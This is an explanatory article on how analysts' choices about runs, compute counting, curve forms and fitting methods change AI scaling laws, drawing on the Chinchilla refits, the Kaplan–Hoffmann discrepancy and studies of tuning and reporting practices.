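# Reducing analyst discretion when fitting AI capability against compute

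## What is fitted when AI capability is plotted against compute, and what does the analyst decide?

A scaling law is a fitted equation that relates an AI model's performance to the resources used to train it, most often compute. Developers use scaling laws to plan expensive training runs from the results of cheap ones. Forecasters use similar curves to estimate what future systems will be able to do and how much compute a given ability will take. The method grew out of studies of how models improve with more data. Researchers later turned to model size and compute, as *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) recounts.

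To fit a scaling law, an analyst trains or collects models, measures them, picks an equation and adjusts its constants until the curve runs close to the data points. Several choices are defensible at each stage, and analyst discretion is the freedom to choose among them, especially after seeing the results. The analyst can reduce this discretion by fixing choices in advance or using a stated procedure to make them. Where discretion remains, the analyst can show how much the result changes under different choices.

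### Compute, loss and task scores

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations), that training a model takes. The usual approximation is

C ≈ 6ND

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training text. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, explained the factor of 6. For each token, the forward pass that produces a prediction takes about 2N operations, a multiplication and an addition per parameter. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as many, and the sum is 6N. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained a model called Chinchilla with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens.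 Its compute comes to 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.4 × 10¹²), or about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

The formula 6ND omits some of the computation, which *Don't be lazy* (2025) lists as embeddings (the layers that turn tokens into numbers), attention, layer normalisation, nonlinearities and biases. For Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, 6ND gives 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP, an eighth less than the 5.76 × 10²³ that Hoffmann and colleagues report. Research groups also disagree about which parameters to count in N. Kaplan's group excluded embedding parameters and Hoffmann's group included them, a difference that *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) examines.

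Analysts must partly guess a model's compute when its developer has not published the training details. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) estimated the training text of OpenAI's GPT-2 at 28 billion tokens, by comparison with the corpus for GPT-3, and gave no figure for GPT-4. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025), a survey of 51 scaling-law papers, estimated GPT-2's training text at 100 billion tokens. GPT-2's position on the compute axis therefore differs by a factor of about 3.6 depending on which estimate is used.

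The analyst plots either model loss or a task score on the vertical axis. Model loss is the average prediction error on held-out text, usually measured as the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the actual next token. A loss of 2 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) corresponds to a typical probability of about 13.5%. A task score is a measure such as the share of exam questions a model answers correctly, and it always lies between 0 and 100%.

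Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, argue that anyone can test whether loss falls as a power law in compute, because the loss might stop falling. Whether new abilities emerge with scale is not testable, they argue, until somebody states which abilities will appear and when. They also call the loss claim uninteresting on its own. That understates its value to engineers, who use it to plan training runs, but it is fair about forecasting, because loss follows a more regular trend but is not what most readers of a forecast want to know about.

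The points come either from a training ladder or from released models. A training ladder is a set of models that one team trains at increasing scale with one recipe. Hoffmann's group trained over 400 of them, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters. Released models come from different developers with different recipes. They include the systems that people use, but their data, architecture and later training vary along with compute, so the slope against compute also includes the effects of other improvements. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) handles the spread in accuracy among models with similar pre-training compute by fitting a high quantile at each compute level. The resulting curve shows what a well-made model can attain, which is higher than the average model's accuracy.

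### Three curves

For model loss the standard equation is a power law with a floor:

L = E + A·C^(−γ)

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, because text is never fully predictable. A sets the size of the part that compute can remove, and γ sets how fast that part shrinks. Suppose E is 1.7 nats, a model's loss is 2.1 and γ is 0.15. The removable part is the difference between the loss and E, which is 0.4. Ten times the compute multiplies it by 10^(−0.15), or about 0.71, so the loss falls to about 1.98.

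Kaplan and colleagues fitted the same curve without E and obtained an exponent of about 0.050, while noting that the trend must flatten before loss reaches zero. Hoffmann and colleagues wrote the law in two variables, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, with one term for limited model size (N) and one for limited data (D). This reduces to the one-variable form if every run splits its compute between N and D in the best way. N then grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and D as C^(α/(α+β)), so both terms shrink at the same rate, with γ = αβ/(α+β). A run with too large a model for its data will lie above the curve, and the analyst must decide whether to include it in the fit.

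Task scores need a curve with a ceiling, and many analysts use a sigmoid in log compute:

S = S₀ + (S_max − S₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

S₀ is the score at very low compute (25% for guessing among four options), and S_max is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the score is halfway between S₀ and S_max, and B is the steepness of the curve. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) uses a curve of this shape for the pass rates of models trained with reinforcement learning.

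The simplest option is a straight line in log compute, S = a + b·log₁₀C, where b is the number of points gained for each tenfold increase in compute. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls this line "log-linear", but *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses the same term for a power law, which is straight only when both axes are logarithmic.

Over a limited range, the line and the sigmoid can be almost impossible to tell apart. Suppose a sigmoid runs from 0 to 100%, with its midpoint at 10²² FLOP and B = 0.5. It climbs from 24% at 10²¹ FLOP to 76% at 10²³, and a straight line through those two points stays within about one percentage point of it over that range. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the sigmoid gives 91% and the line gives 102%, which is above the maximum possible score. The line reaches 95% at 5.4 × 10²³ FLOP, while the sigmoid reaches it at 3.6 × 10²⁴, nearly seven times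 as much compute.

### From raw runs to a published forecast

A residual is the gap between an observed point and the curve. The fitting objective combines all the residuals into one measure of misfit, and a computer searches for the parameter values that minimize it. Least squares adds up the squared residuals, so one distant point can shift the whole curve. The Huber objective squares small residuals but counts large ones only in proportion to their size, so distant points affect the curve less. Papers often call the objective a "loss" too, but it is distinct from model loss.

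A bootstrap interval comes from refitting the curve to many random samples of the data and recording how much the estimates vary. Hoffmann and colleagues drew 80% of their data 100 times and reported the range from the 10th to the 90th percentile. Extrapolation means reading the curve beyond the data, and a survey by Li and colleagues found no consensus on how many orders of magnitude it can safely cover. *Small-Scale Experiments* gives a more favorable view of small models than the survey does. Its laws hold even at a few million parameters with rigorous tuning, but it still recommends extrapolating with care.

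Suppose a team has trained 40 language models, each with between 10¹⁹ and 10²² FLOP, and wants to publish how much compute this recipe would need to score 80% on a mathematics test. The team must make seven decisions.

1. It decides which runs to keep. Published studies have dropped their smallest models, early checkpoints (copies saved partway through training) and badly performing outliers. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* reports steadier fits without the very early, low-compute points.

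2. It decides how to count compute: by 6ND or operation by operation, with embeddings or without. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* measures compute in GPU-hours for some fits and in optimiser steps for others, and its coefficients mean something only on the scale in question.

3. It picks a metric. Accuracy is one candidate and loss on the same questions is another. The score can come from the final checkpoint or from the median of the last several.

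4. It picks a functional form, here a line or a sigmoid, and says whether the ceiling is free or fixed at 100%.

5. It picks a fitting method, which covers the objective, the search algorithm and the starting values. A search can settle on a mediocre solution near its starting point, and for this reason Hoffmann's group started from a grid of 4,500 points. Many teams take logarithms and fit a straight line, although Li and colleagues warn that this exaggerates errors at small values.

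6. It decides when the fit is good enough. The test could be the share of variance that the curve explains, or its error on the largest runs if the team has held those back. Most of the papers in the survey report no meaningful validation.

7. It decides what to report. The same curve yields an exponent, a predicted score at a given budget or a capability threshold, meaning the compute at which the curve reaches a stated score or changes direction. Each can appear with an interval or without one.

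Even if each of the seven decisions has only two defensible options, there are 2⁷ = 128 possible analyses, and the team will normally publish one. Readers often cannot tell which one. Of the 51 papers that Li and colleagues surveyed, 28 describe their curve fitting and 19 provide analysis code.

### Bias without bad faith

Psychologists ran into this problem before AI researchers did. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) introduced the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for the decisions a scientist makes while collecting and analysing data. In roughly 30 articles that discarded reaction times as too fast, they found cut-offs of 100, 150, 200 and 300 milliseconds, among others. None of these is wrong, so a researcher can justify any of them. They argue that bias can arise without malice when the right choice is ambiguous and the researcher wants a particular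 result.

Simulations show how much an analyst's choices can raise the rate of false findings. In 15,000 random samples with no real effect, a standard test should report an effect 5% of the time. A choice between two outcome measures raised that rate to 9.5%, and the option to add participants after a first look raised it to 7.7%. Flexibility over a control variable raised it to 11.7%, and the option to drop an experimental condition raised it to 12.6%. A researcher who used all four found a false effect in 60.7% of samples.

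Replication Index's *False False Positive Psychology* (2021) objects that no single practice raises the false-positive rate above 12.6%, and that anyone who combines all four in every study is close to fraud. The objection is reasonable for psychology but has less force for curve fitting, where every fit requires all seven decisions. Still, making seven decisions is different from trying every option and keeping the best, and a false-positive rate has no direct counterpart for an exponent or a threshold. The simulations show that small freedoms compound, but not how far off a scaling law is as a result.

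Gelman and Loken (2013) argue in *The garden of forking paths* that an analyst can bias a result even if she runs only one analysis. They worry about the researcher who performs one test but would have performed another had the data come out differently. They place this case between a test whose details were settled in advance and "fishing", in which the researcher runs many tests and reports the best. Suppose an analyst plots 40 losses, sees that the two smallest models lie above the trend, drops them as unstable and fits once. She would have kept them had they fallen on the trend, and she might have looked for a fault in the learning rate of the two largest models had those been out of line. Each step is sensible and she fitted only once, but every exclusion moves the data towards the curve she expected.

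Gelman and Loken add that the problem is minor when real differences are large and measurement error is small. Loss on a carefully run training ladder probably comes close to meeting these conditions, at least within the range of the data. Benchmark scores from a few dozen released models are much further from meeting them.

### Three sources of error

Discussions of uncertain forecasts often run together three things that need different remedies.

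Random error arises because training is partly random. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) defines loss as an expected value over the training data and the randomness of training, so each run is a single draw. Training the same model again with another random seed will give a slightly different loss. More runs reduce this error, and a bootstrap interval estimates its size.

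If the analyst chooses the wrong type of curve, more runs over the same compute range will not reduce the resulting error. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, a line and a sigmoid both match the observations used for fitting but give different predictions beyond them, and which one extrapolates better varies by benchmark and training run. On one mathematics benchmark, the sigmoid's fitted ceiling was 90.4% for one training run. For another it was 100%, because the fit did not allow a higher value. The paper does not interpret either number as a real limit on performance. A bootstrap interval around such a ceiling could be narrow and still exclude the true value, because every resample is fitted with the same equation.

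Variation from the analyst's choices is the spread of answers that competent people would get from the same evidence. Hoffmann and colleagues, unusually, published three estimates of the same quantity, the exponent a in the rule that the best model size grows with compute C as C^a. Taking the lowest loss across training curves gave 0.50, with a bootstrap interval of 0.488 to 0.502. Comparing models of equal compute gave 0.49. Fitting the two-variable equation gave 0.46, well outside that interval. For Gopher's compute budget, the equation implied a best size of 40 billion parameters, but the team went on to train a model with 70 billion. The three methods used partly different runs, so choice of method does not account for the whole gap, and a later team could not recover the published equation from reconstructed data. Even so, the bootstrap interval did not include the variation that a change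 of method could produce.

If every analyst fits a straight line, the variation due to their choices will be small, but they may all have fitted the wrong curve.

### Rules and records

A pre-specified rule is a rule for data, fitting or judgement that the analyst writes down before examining the results. For example, *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) uses five criteria for an adequate fit that were set before anyone inspected the results. None of its core fits met all five. If the analyst follows such a rule, the results can't influence the choices it covers. But outsiders have to take the analyst's word that the rule was written first.

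Preregistration supplies the missing evidence by creating a dated public record of the plan or forecast before the outcome is known. In 2011, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn asked only for full disclosure, but they came to prefer preregistration because others can verify it (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2018). It also lets researchers make choices, such as an unusual exclusion, that would look suspicious if disclosed only afterwards. Neither device ensures that the rule is a good one, since a team can preregister a straight-line fit and still make a wrong forecast.

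A team that builds a training ladder can preregister its plan before the first run, but an analyst of released models usually starts with public scores that she may well have seen. For existing data sets, Simmons and colleagues recommend full disclosure and showing that the result holds under many equally valid specifications. The analyst can still preregister a forecast for models not yet released.

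## How much do choices about runs and fitting method change a scaling law?

Two research groups fitted the same equation to many of the same training runs and came out with different advice on how large a model to build. Hoffmann and colleagues trained the models. They wanted to know how to divide a fixed compute budget between model size and training text, and they described model loss by the two-variable law

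L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N counts parameters, D counts training tokens and E is the floor. A and α describe how loss falls as the model grows, and B and β how it falls with more text.

### One dataset, fitted twice

Hoffmann's group estimated the best division in three ways. First, they trained each model size for four different lengths and recorded which size had reached the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of compute. Second, they chose nine compute budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, trained models of many sizes at each, and fitted a parabola to loss against the logarithm of model size. The bottom of each parabola gives the best size for that budget. Third, they fitted the equation to the final losses from both sets of runs. Researchers call these Approaches 1, 2 and 3, but "parabola method" and "surface fit" are easier names to remember for the last two.

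Fitting the surface requires a numerical search over five parameters. For each run, a Huber objective compares the logarithms of the predicted and observed losses, treating errors above about 0.1% of the loss as large. The search algorithm, L-BFGS, lowers this objective using its slope and a running estimate of its curvature. The group ran the search from 4,500 starting points and kept the best result.

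A short calculation turns the fitted equation into a recommendation. With C = 6ND, the number of tokens is D = C/(6N), and the loss at a fixed budget depends on N alone:

L = E + A·N^(−α) + B·(6N/C)^β

Setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives αA/N^α = βB/D^β. At the best size, in other words, 1% more parameters would lower the loss by as much as 1% more tokens. Solving for N gives

N_opt = G·(C/6)^a, with a = β/(α+β) and G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β))

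E has dropped out. The exponent a depends only on α and β, while A and B set the level.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, repeated the surface fit with data from a published figure. They recovered 245 runs by reading model size and compute from the position of each point and loss from its colour, to an accuracy of about 0.01. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026), which reuses the reconstruction, reports that the runs span 57 million to 16 billion parameters and 245 million to 318 billion tokens. Five runs, all with fewer than 0.4 training tokens per parameter, had losses up to 70% higher than others of similar compute, for no known reason. The main refit excludes them.

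The table lists four versions of the law. The last three columns come from the formula above, evaluated at Gopher's compute budget, which Hoffmann's group give as 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP. That is nearly 200 times the largest budget in their parabola experiment.

| Fit | E | A | α | B | β | a | Best size (billion parameters) | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, rounded as printed | 1.69 | 406.4 | 0.34 | 410.7 | 0.28 | 0.452 | 32 | 93 |
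| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 | 0.456 | 40 | 59 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, 240 runs | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 | 0.513 | 72 | 18 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, all 245 runs | 1.89 | 463.3 | 0.345 | 12530 | 0.452 | 0.567 | 123 | 6 |

At Chinchilla's compute budget, the refit on 240 runs gives almost exactly the 70 billion parameters that Hoffmann's group chose, and it agrees with their other two methods. Their own surface fit gives a little over half that size. The gap grows with the budget, and at 10²⁶ FLOP their surface fit with unrounded coefficients gives about 420 billion parameters, while the refit gives about 1 trillion.

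The main cause was that the code used by Hoffmann's group averaged the Huber values over the runs instead of summing them, as one of the lead authors later confirmed. L-BFGS stops when another step would barely change the objective, and averaging over some 400 runs makes every change about 400 times smaller, so the search ended before it reached the best parameters. In 2022, the group had instead explained the low exponent by saying that the Huber objective gave less weight to runs with little compute and that the best model size seemed to bend downwards at high compute. This was a reasonable reading of the output, and readers could not have told from the paper that the optimiser had stopped early.

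The same fault made the error bars far too small. Each bootstrap refit had also stopped near its starting values, so the refits hardly differed, and the original interval for a was 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues put the standard error at 0.018, which makes an 80% interval about 0.05 wide. They calculate that getting an interval as narrow as the original would require about 600,000 training runs.

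Rounding added further error. The paper gives β as 0.28, while comments in its source file give 0.2849. Rounding raises the data term by about 13% at 10¹¹ tokens and accounts for most of the visible misfit between the printed equation and the reconstructed losses. At Gopher's compute budget, it also lowers the recommended model size by 8 billion parameters.

The last row of the table shows the effect of keeping five of the 245 runs, about 2% of the data. Keeping them raises β from 0.366 to 0.452 and increases the best estimate of the recommended model size at Gopher's budget by more than half, to about 120 billion parameters. Besiroglu and colleagues report a = 0.512 for this fit, but their α and β give 0.567. They consider the fit consistent with 20 tokens per parameter, and its uncertainty is large, with a standard error for B about five times B.

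The original equation and the refit are hard to tell apart within the range of the data. For a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, both give a loss of 2.53 nats. The original has a lower floor and a larger data term, and these two differences cancel. At larger scales they no longer cancel, and the equations predict different losses and different best model sizes.

### The bias in the parabola method

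The parabola method avoids the five-parameter search, and many organisations have used it, including Meta, DeepSeek and Microsoft. In *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) show that it can be wrong even with perfect data. They generated noiseless losses from a known equation, applied the method and compared its answer with the true optimum. The method was exact when α and β were equal and the model sizes were centred on the optimum, but wrong when α and β differed.

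At a fixed compute budget, loss rises below the best model size because the model is too small, and above it because the model has seen too little text. The exponent α governs the first rise and β the second. If the exponents differ, loss rises more steeply on one side than the other. A fitted parabola is symmetric, so its minimum shifts away from the best size towards the gentler side, and it shifts further when the sampled sizes cover a wider range.

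This shift multiplies the best size by the same factor at every budget, so the exponent a comes out right but every recommended size is off by that factor. Czech and colleagues found that, with Hoffmann's exponents, the method underestimates the best number of tokens at 10²⁴ FLOP by 0.3% if the sampled sizes run from half to twice the optimum, and by 5.1% if they run from a sixteenth to sixteen times the optimum. On a surface where α is three times β, the errors are 1.7% and 23%.

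Badly centred sampling adds another error. A team has to choose which model sizes to train before it knows the best one, so the sizes it picks will often be centred above or below it. A constant offset again leaves the exponent intact. If the offset grows with the budget, the exponent changes too, and the error grows the further the fit is extrapolated. In simulations that combined a drift or offset of up to a factor of three with unequal exponents, errors at 10²⁴ FLOP reached about 35%, though in some combinations the errors partly cancelled. Czech and colleagues see signs of off-centre sampling in the published curves for Chinchilla, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's models.

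They also refitted the Llama 3 data, again taken from a published figure. At the 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP used for the largest Llama 3 model, the parabola method gives about 60% more tokens than the surface fit. If the surface fit is right, using the parabola method's token count would waste 6.5% of the compute, or about $1.4 million, with a 90% interval from $412,000 to $2.9 million. Nobody knows the true optimum for Llama 3, so these figures measure a disagreement between two methods, and they assume that the two-variable law is correct.

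Cleaning the data made the methods agree more closely. When Czech and colleagues removed off-centre points and budgets whose curves were too flat to locate a minimum, the estimated waste nearly disappeared for the Llama 3 data and fell from 37.9% to 12.5% for the Chinchilla data. But cleaning requires thresholds, such as how far a point may lie from the minimum and how few points a budget may keep, and another analyst could set them differently.

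Their preferred remedy is to search over only α and β when fitting the surface. Once those two are fixed, E, A and B enter the equation linearly, so ordinary least squares finds them in one step. In one test case, reducing the search from five parameters to two cut the condition number, the ratio between the steepest and flattest curvature of the objective, from about 3.5 × 10¹¹ to 11. A two-parameter search also takes little enough compute to run on a dense grid, so the starting point hardly matters.

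The team then compared the methods on noisy data under deliberately unfavourable conditions, with unequal exponents and drifting samples. In 9,216 fits per method, the worst error in a was 716% for the parabolas, 296% for a surface fit from a single random start, 44% for Hoffmann's recipe with its grid of starting points, and 34% for the two-parameter search.

In their survey, Li and colleagues reasoned that fitting the best ratio directly is often preferable when nobody needs to predict the loss itself, because extra parameters add noise and make the search harder. The simulations weaken that argument. Even with equal exponents and perfect centring, where the parabolas have no bias, the exponent estimates from the parabolas had about eight times the variance of those from the surface fit. The surface fit is the better default, provided that the analyst checks that the search has converged,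 which Hoffmann's group had not done.

Changing the objective matters less than leaving out runs. Czech and colleagues fitted 217 of the reconstructed Chinchilla runs and obtained a = 0.5665 with squared errors in the loss, and 0.557 with either squared errors in its logarithm or a Huber objective. All three values are close to the one implied by Besiroglu's fit to all 245 runs and well above the 0.513 that came from leaving five runs out.

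### Why Kaplan's and Hoffmann's groups disagreed

A larger disagreement arose before anyone fitted a curve. According to Kaplan's group, a tenfold increase in compute requires a model 5.5 times as large and only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann's group concluded that both should grow by a factor of about 3.2. Kaplan's exponent for model size was originally 0.88, and 0.73 after an adjustment for batch size (the amount of text the model processes between updates). Extrapolated to Gopher's compute budget, the adjusted law gives about 800 billion parameters, while the unadjusted law gives about 3.7 trillion, which is more than fifty times the size of Chinchilla.

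Porian, Wortsman and colleagues traced the causes of the gap in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*. They analysed over 900 training runs with 16 model sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters, on two text collections. They reproduced Kaplan's result, then changed one thing at a time, keeping earlier changes except where noted in the table. R² is the share of variation that the fitted power law explains.

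| Setup | a, OpenWebText2 | a, RefinedWeb | R², RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's setup | 0.864 | 0.835 | 0.999 |
| Count the last layer's compute | 0.699 | 0.706 | 0.998 |
| Shorten the warmup | 0.603 | 0.602 | 0.993 |
| Match learning-rate decay to run length | 0.574 | 0.571 | 0.998 |
| Tune the optimiser for each size, without decay | 0.518 | 0.497 | 0.997 |

The last layer of a language model turns its internal state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan's compute count left out this layer, which accounts for about 10% of the total for the larger models in the study and about 90% for the smallest. Because the omitted share depends on model size, leaving it out changes the slope of the fitted scaling law.

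Warmup is the opening phase of training, in which the learning rate (the size of each update) rises gradually. Kaplan's group used the same warmup for every model, about 1.6 billion tokens. At small budgets, the best number of training tokens was close to this or below it. Small models therefore had to train for too long to get through the warmup, which made small models trained on a lot of text seem the best use of a small budget. Larger models didn't have this problem, so the best number of tokens appeared to rise only slowly with budget, and the exponent for model size came out too high.

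The remaining gap came mostly from tuning. With Kaplan's fixed batch size, a small model made only a few hundred updates at the compute budget for which its size was optimal. Porian and colleagues chose batch size and learning rate separately for each model size, along with a setting that controls how long the optimiser averages over past updates, and this brought the exponent to 0.5. Matching the learning-rate decay to the length of each run moved the exponent by only about 0.03, although Hoffmann's group had blamed the learning-rate schedule. The final experiment reached 0.5 with no decay.

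When researchers correct several faults in sequence, each one's apparent contribution can depend on the order. Porian's group ran an experiment that allows a check of this for tuning. Tuning the settings first, with Kaplan's warmup and compute count still in place, lowered the exponent on RefinedWeb by 0.118, to 0.717. Tuning after correcting the warmup and compute count lowered it by 0.105, from 0.602 to 0.497. Neither case used decay. The order made little difference to the estimated effect of tuning.

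A high R² does not show that a fit is right. The power law that gave an exponent of 0.835 explained 99.9% of the variation, and its 95% interval ran from 0.82 to 0.85, well above 0.5. If errors in measuring or training the small models change smoothly with scale, they produce a smooth but wrong line. Testing how well the loss extrapolated did separate the setups. Porian and colleagues fitted a power law with a floor to the lowest loss at each compute budget, and it extrapolated well for the tuned models and poorly for the others. When they trained a 901-million-parameter model at about 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, its loss of 2.943 fell on the predicted trend.

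According to the paper, all of these faults matter less as models grow. The last layer becomes a small part of the total, any fixed warmup becomes short relative to the training run, and large models are less sensitive to their settings. The faults still do harm because analysts use small models to make claims about large ones.

Some disagreement may also reflect real differences between training sets. DeepSeek reported an exponent of 0.578 on OpenWebText2, while Porian's group found 0.518. DeepSeek attributed its higher value to the quality of the text. Porian and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek's runs repeated some of the text, because the collection is small, but neither group has settled the matter.

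### How much tuning small models need

*Small-Scale Experiments* identifies tuning as the most important choice. It fitted laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters, used models of 67 to 134 million for validation, and tested the predictions at 268 million. It also varied the number of hyperparameter configurations (combinations of settings such as learning rate) tried at each scale. With 4 configurations, no law was visible, and with 16, none could be estimated reliably. With 64, a law appeared but extrapolated weakly. The law predicted accurately only with 256.

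Good settings are rarer for small models. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A team that tries four random configurations has about a 28% chance of finding at least one that good at the smaller size and a 73% chance at the larger.

Equal tuning effort at every size thus leaves the small models further from their best, which makes the fitted line too steep, so extrapolating it overestimates the performance of larger models. *Scaling Laws Under the Microscope* (2022) had already described this effect in fine-tuned language models. Researchers commonly reused settings chosen for a larger model, BERT-Base, on smaller ones. Without separate tuning for each size, the fitted line was steeper and predicted better scores for the large model than it achieved.

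The other choices in *Small-Scale Experiments* mattered less. Tuning separately for each combination of model size and data reduced the squared error on the test models by 50%, and decaying the learning rate reduced it by 98%, but a rough law was visible without either. Six ways of counting parameters all gave reasonable laws. Porian and colleagues found that counting the last layer had a large effect, but they measured how the best model size grows with compute, while *Small-Scale Experiments* measured how well the law predicts loss. A change in the count can alter how the best model size grows while barely affecting the loss predictions.

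A search over 256 configurations is feasible at this scale because the smallest models train in under an hour on a single GPU. However, analysts must also decide when to stop searching. Two teams with the same models will report different laws if they stop at different points, and a reader can interpret the results only if both report how many configurations they tried.

### Which runs and checkpoints enter the fit

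Li and colleagues tested many such choices by changing one part of the analysis at a time and comparing the resulting estimates of the best model size. They used the reconstructed Chinchilla data, the runs from Porian's group and their own models with 12 million to 1 billion parameters.

The choice of runs could determine the fitted optimal ratio of training tokens to parameters. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) argues that robust extrapolation depends on how well the runs cover this ratio. For budgets above 10²² FLOP, the fitted optimum was below 18 when the fit included only models with at most 18 tokens per parameter, and above 22 when it included only models with at least 22. An analyst who already believes in a ratio of 20 and trains models mostly on one side of it may therefore get a result that partly reflects that belief.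 Fitting only models with up to about 100 million parameters also changed the result a lot.

Li's group also tested what happens when a team does not tune the learning rate. They fitted laws to models that all used the learning rate best for the largest model, then to models that all used the rate best for the smallest. The results varied dramatically. The fit with the lowest objective, meaning the points lay closest to the curve, came from an untuned setup in which every model used the largest model's learning rate. Pooling every run at every learning rate gave nearly the same law as choosing the best run at each size. This surprised the group and seems to conflict with the emphasis on tuning in *Small-Scale Experiments*. However, the learning rate was only one of several settings, and Li's models were mostly larger.

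A team can also choose whether to fit only the final state of each model or to include checkpoints saved during training, which multiplies the number of points without any extra training. Adding checkpoints sometimes gave steadier fits that were closer to Hoffmann's law, but the effect depended on the other decisions. McLeish, Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2025) built a larger test bed in *Gemstones*, with over 4,000 checkpoints from models of up to 2 billion parameters and many combinations of width and depth. Most scaling studies use a single fixed rule for the shape of the model. *Gemstones* found that a scaling law's recommendations can be highly sensitive to the design of the experiment and to the checkpoints used in the fit.

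The most troubling result in Li's refits came from the choice of starting values. When a search on the reconstructed Chinchilla data started from Hoffmann's published parameters, it ended almost exactly where it began, even though the full grid of 4,500 starting points found a fit with a lower objective value. A replicator who starts from the published parameters may therefore confirm them without having tested them. The choice of objective had a smaller effect than most other decisions. Most search algorithms reached similar solutions, and the exceptions followed no clear pattern.

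These refits show that the choices matter, but only roughly how much. A careful team would reject some of the options, such as using only models below 100 million parameters. Li and colleagues also often describe a result by how close it is to Hoffmann's published law, which is a poor standard because the law's parameters turned out to come from an unfinished search.

Most papers do not give readers enough information to judge how much these choices matter. Of the 51 papers in the survey, 45 report a quantified law. Forty describe how the models were trained, 36 define the variables in the equation and 29 describe the evaluation. Only 17 provide the scores or checkpoints needed to refit the law. Fifteen do not explain how they counted parameters or compute. Many do not state how many data points they used, and most of those that do used fewer than 50.

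Li and colleagues propose a checklist with four parts.

- **Hypothesis:** the form of the equation, its variables and units, and the reasons and assumptions behind it.
- **Training setup:** the number and sizes of the models, the source and amount of data, the method of counting parameters and FLOP, and the choice of hyperparameters.
- **Data collection:** the number of checkpoints per model, the evaluation data and metric, any changes to that metric, and whether the checkpoints are public.
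- **Fitting:** the objective, algorithm, settings and starting values, which data the fit used, and how the authors validated the law.

A completed checklist would have helped Besiroglu's group, who had to recover losses from the colours in a figure. It might not have exposed the early stopping, because "L-BFGS from a grid of starting points" was a true description of the method. Only code and data reveal such a fault. The checklist also omits any analyses that a team tried and dropped.

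### Which results hold up

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) reach a more reassuring conclusion in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*. They noticed that the parameter counts in Hoffmann's paper do not match the architectures listed beside them. A standard formula gives counts that differ from the reported ones for all 50 models, by 7.4% on average and 15.2% at most. A modified formula, which counts five blocks of attention weights per layer instead of four, reproduces 44 of the 50 reported counts.

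They refitted the law with each of the three counts, using the code from Besiroglu and colleagues. None of the five fitted parameters changed significantly, and the best ratio of training tokens to model parameters stayed near 20. With each tenfold increase in compute, the ratio fell by 1.2 under the reported counts and by 0.6 under the standard formula, a difference too small to mean much given the uncertainty in the fits.

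Schaeffer and colleagues then deliberately distorted the parameter counts to test the result. Multiplying every count by the same number changed A but barely changed α. The best ratio moved to a new level but stayed flat as compute grew. Adding the same number to every count affected the result more, because it changed small models' counts by a larger proportion. When they added or subtracted up to 40 million parameters, α ranged from 0.199 to 0.481, and the best ratio began to rise or fall with compute. Stretching or compressing the range of sizes had a similar effect. Random noise mostly widened the uncertainty, although it also raised the estimated ratio.

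An error that affects every model in the same proportion shifts the level of a scaling law, while one that affects small models more than large ones changes its slope. Extrapolation then magnifies the error in the slope. This distinction explains much of the evidence from the other studies. Leaving out the last layer, using a fixed warmup, tuning unevenly and letting the sampled sizes drift in the parabola method all affect small models more.

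Schaeffer and colleagues changed only the parameter counts. They kept the same training runs, equation and fitting code, so their tests cannot show what happens when a team drops different outliers or tunes its models less well. The tests do make it unlikely that an error in the parameter counts in Hoffmann's paper undermines its main advice.

That advice is among the more stable results. For language models trained on text with adequate tuning, most careful analyses put the exponent a between about 0.5 and 0.57, and none of them gives Kaplan's 0.88 or even his adjusted 0.73. Predictions of loss within the range of the runs are even more stable, with two different equations giving nearly the same value of about 2.53 nats.

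The individual coefficients are much less certain. In the refit on 240 runs, B is 2,085 with a standard error of 1,293. Czech and colleagues found that on a strongly lopsided surface, large changes in A and B barely affect the objective, even with noise-free data. The coefficients are therefore too uncertain to interpret physically or compare between papers. E is a partial exception, with a standard error of only 0.03, but it rose from 1.69 to 1.82 when the search was run to completion, and to 1.89 when the five outlying runs were restored.

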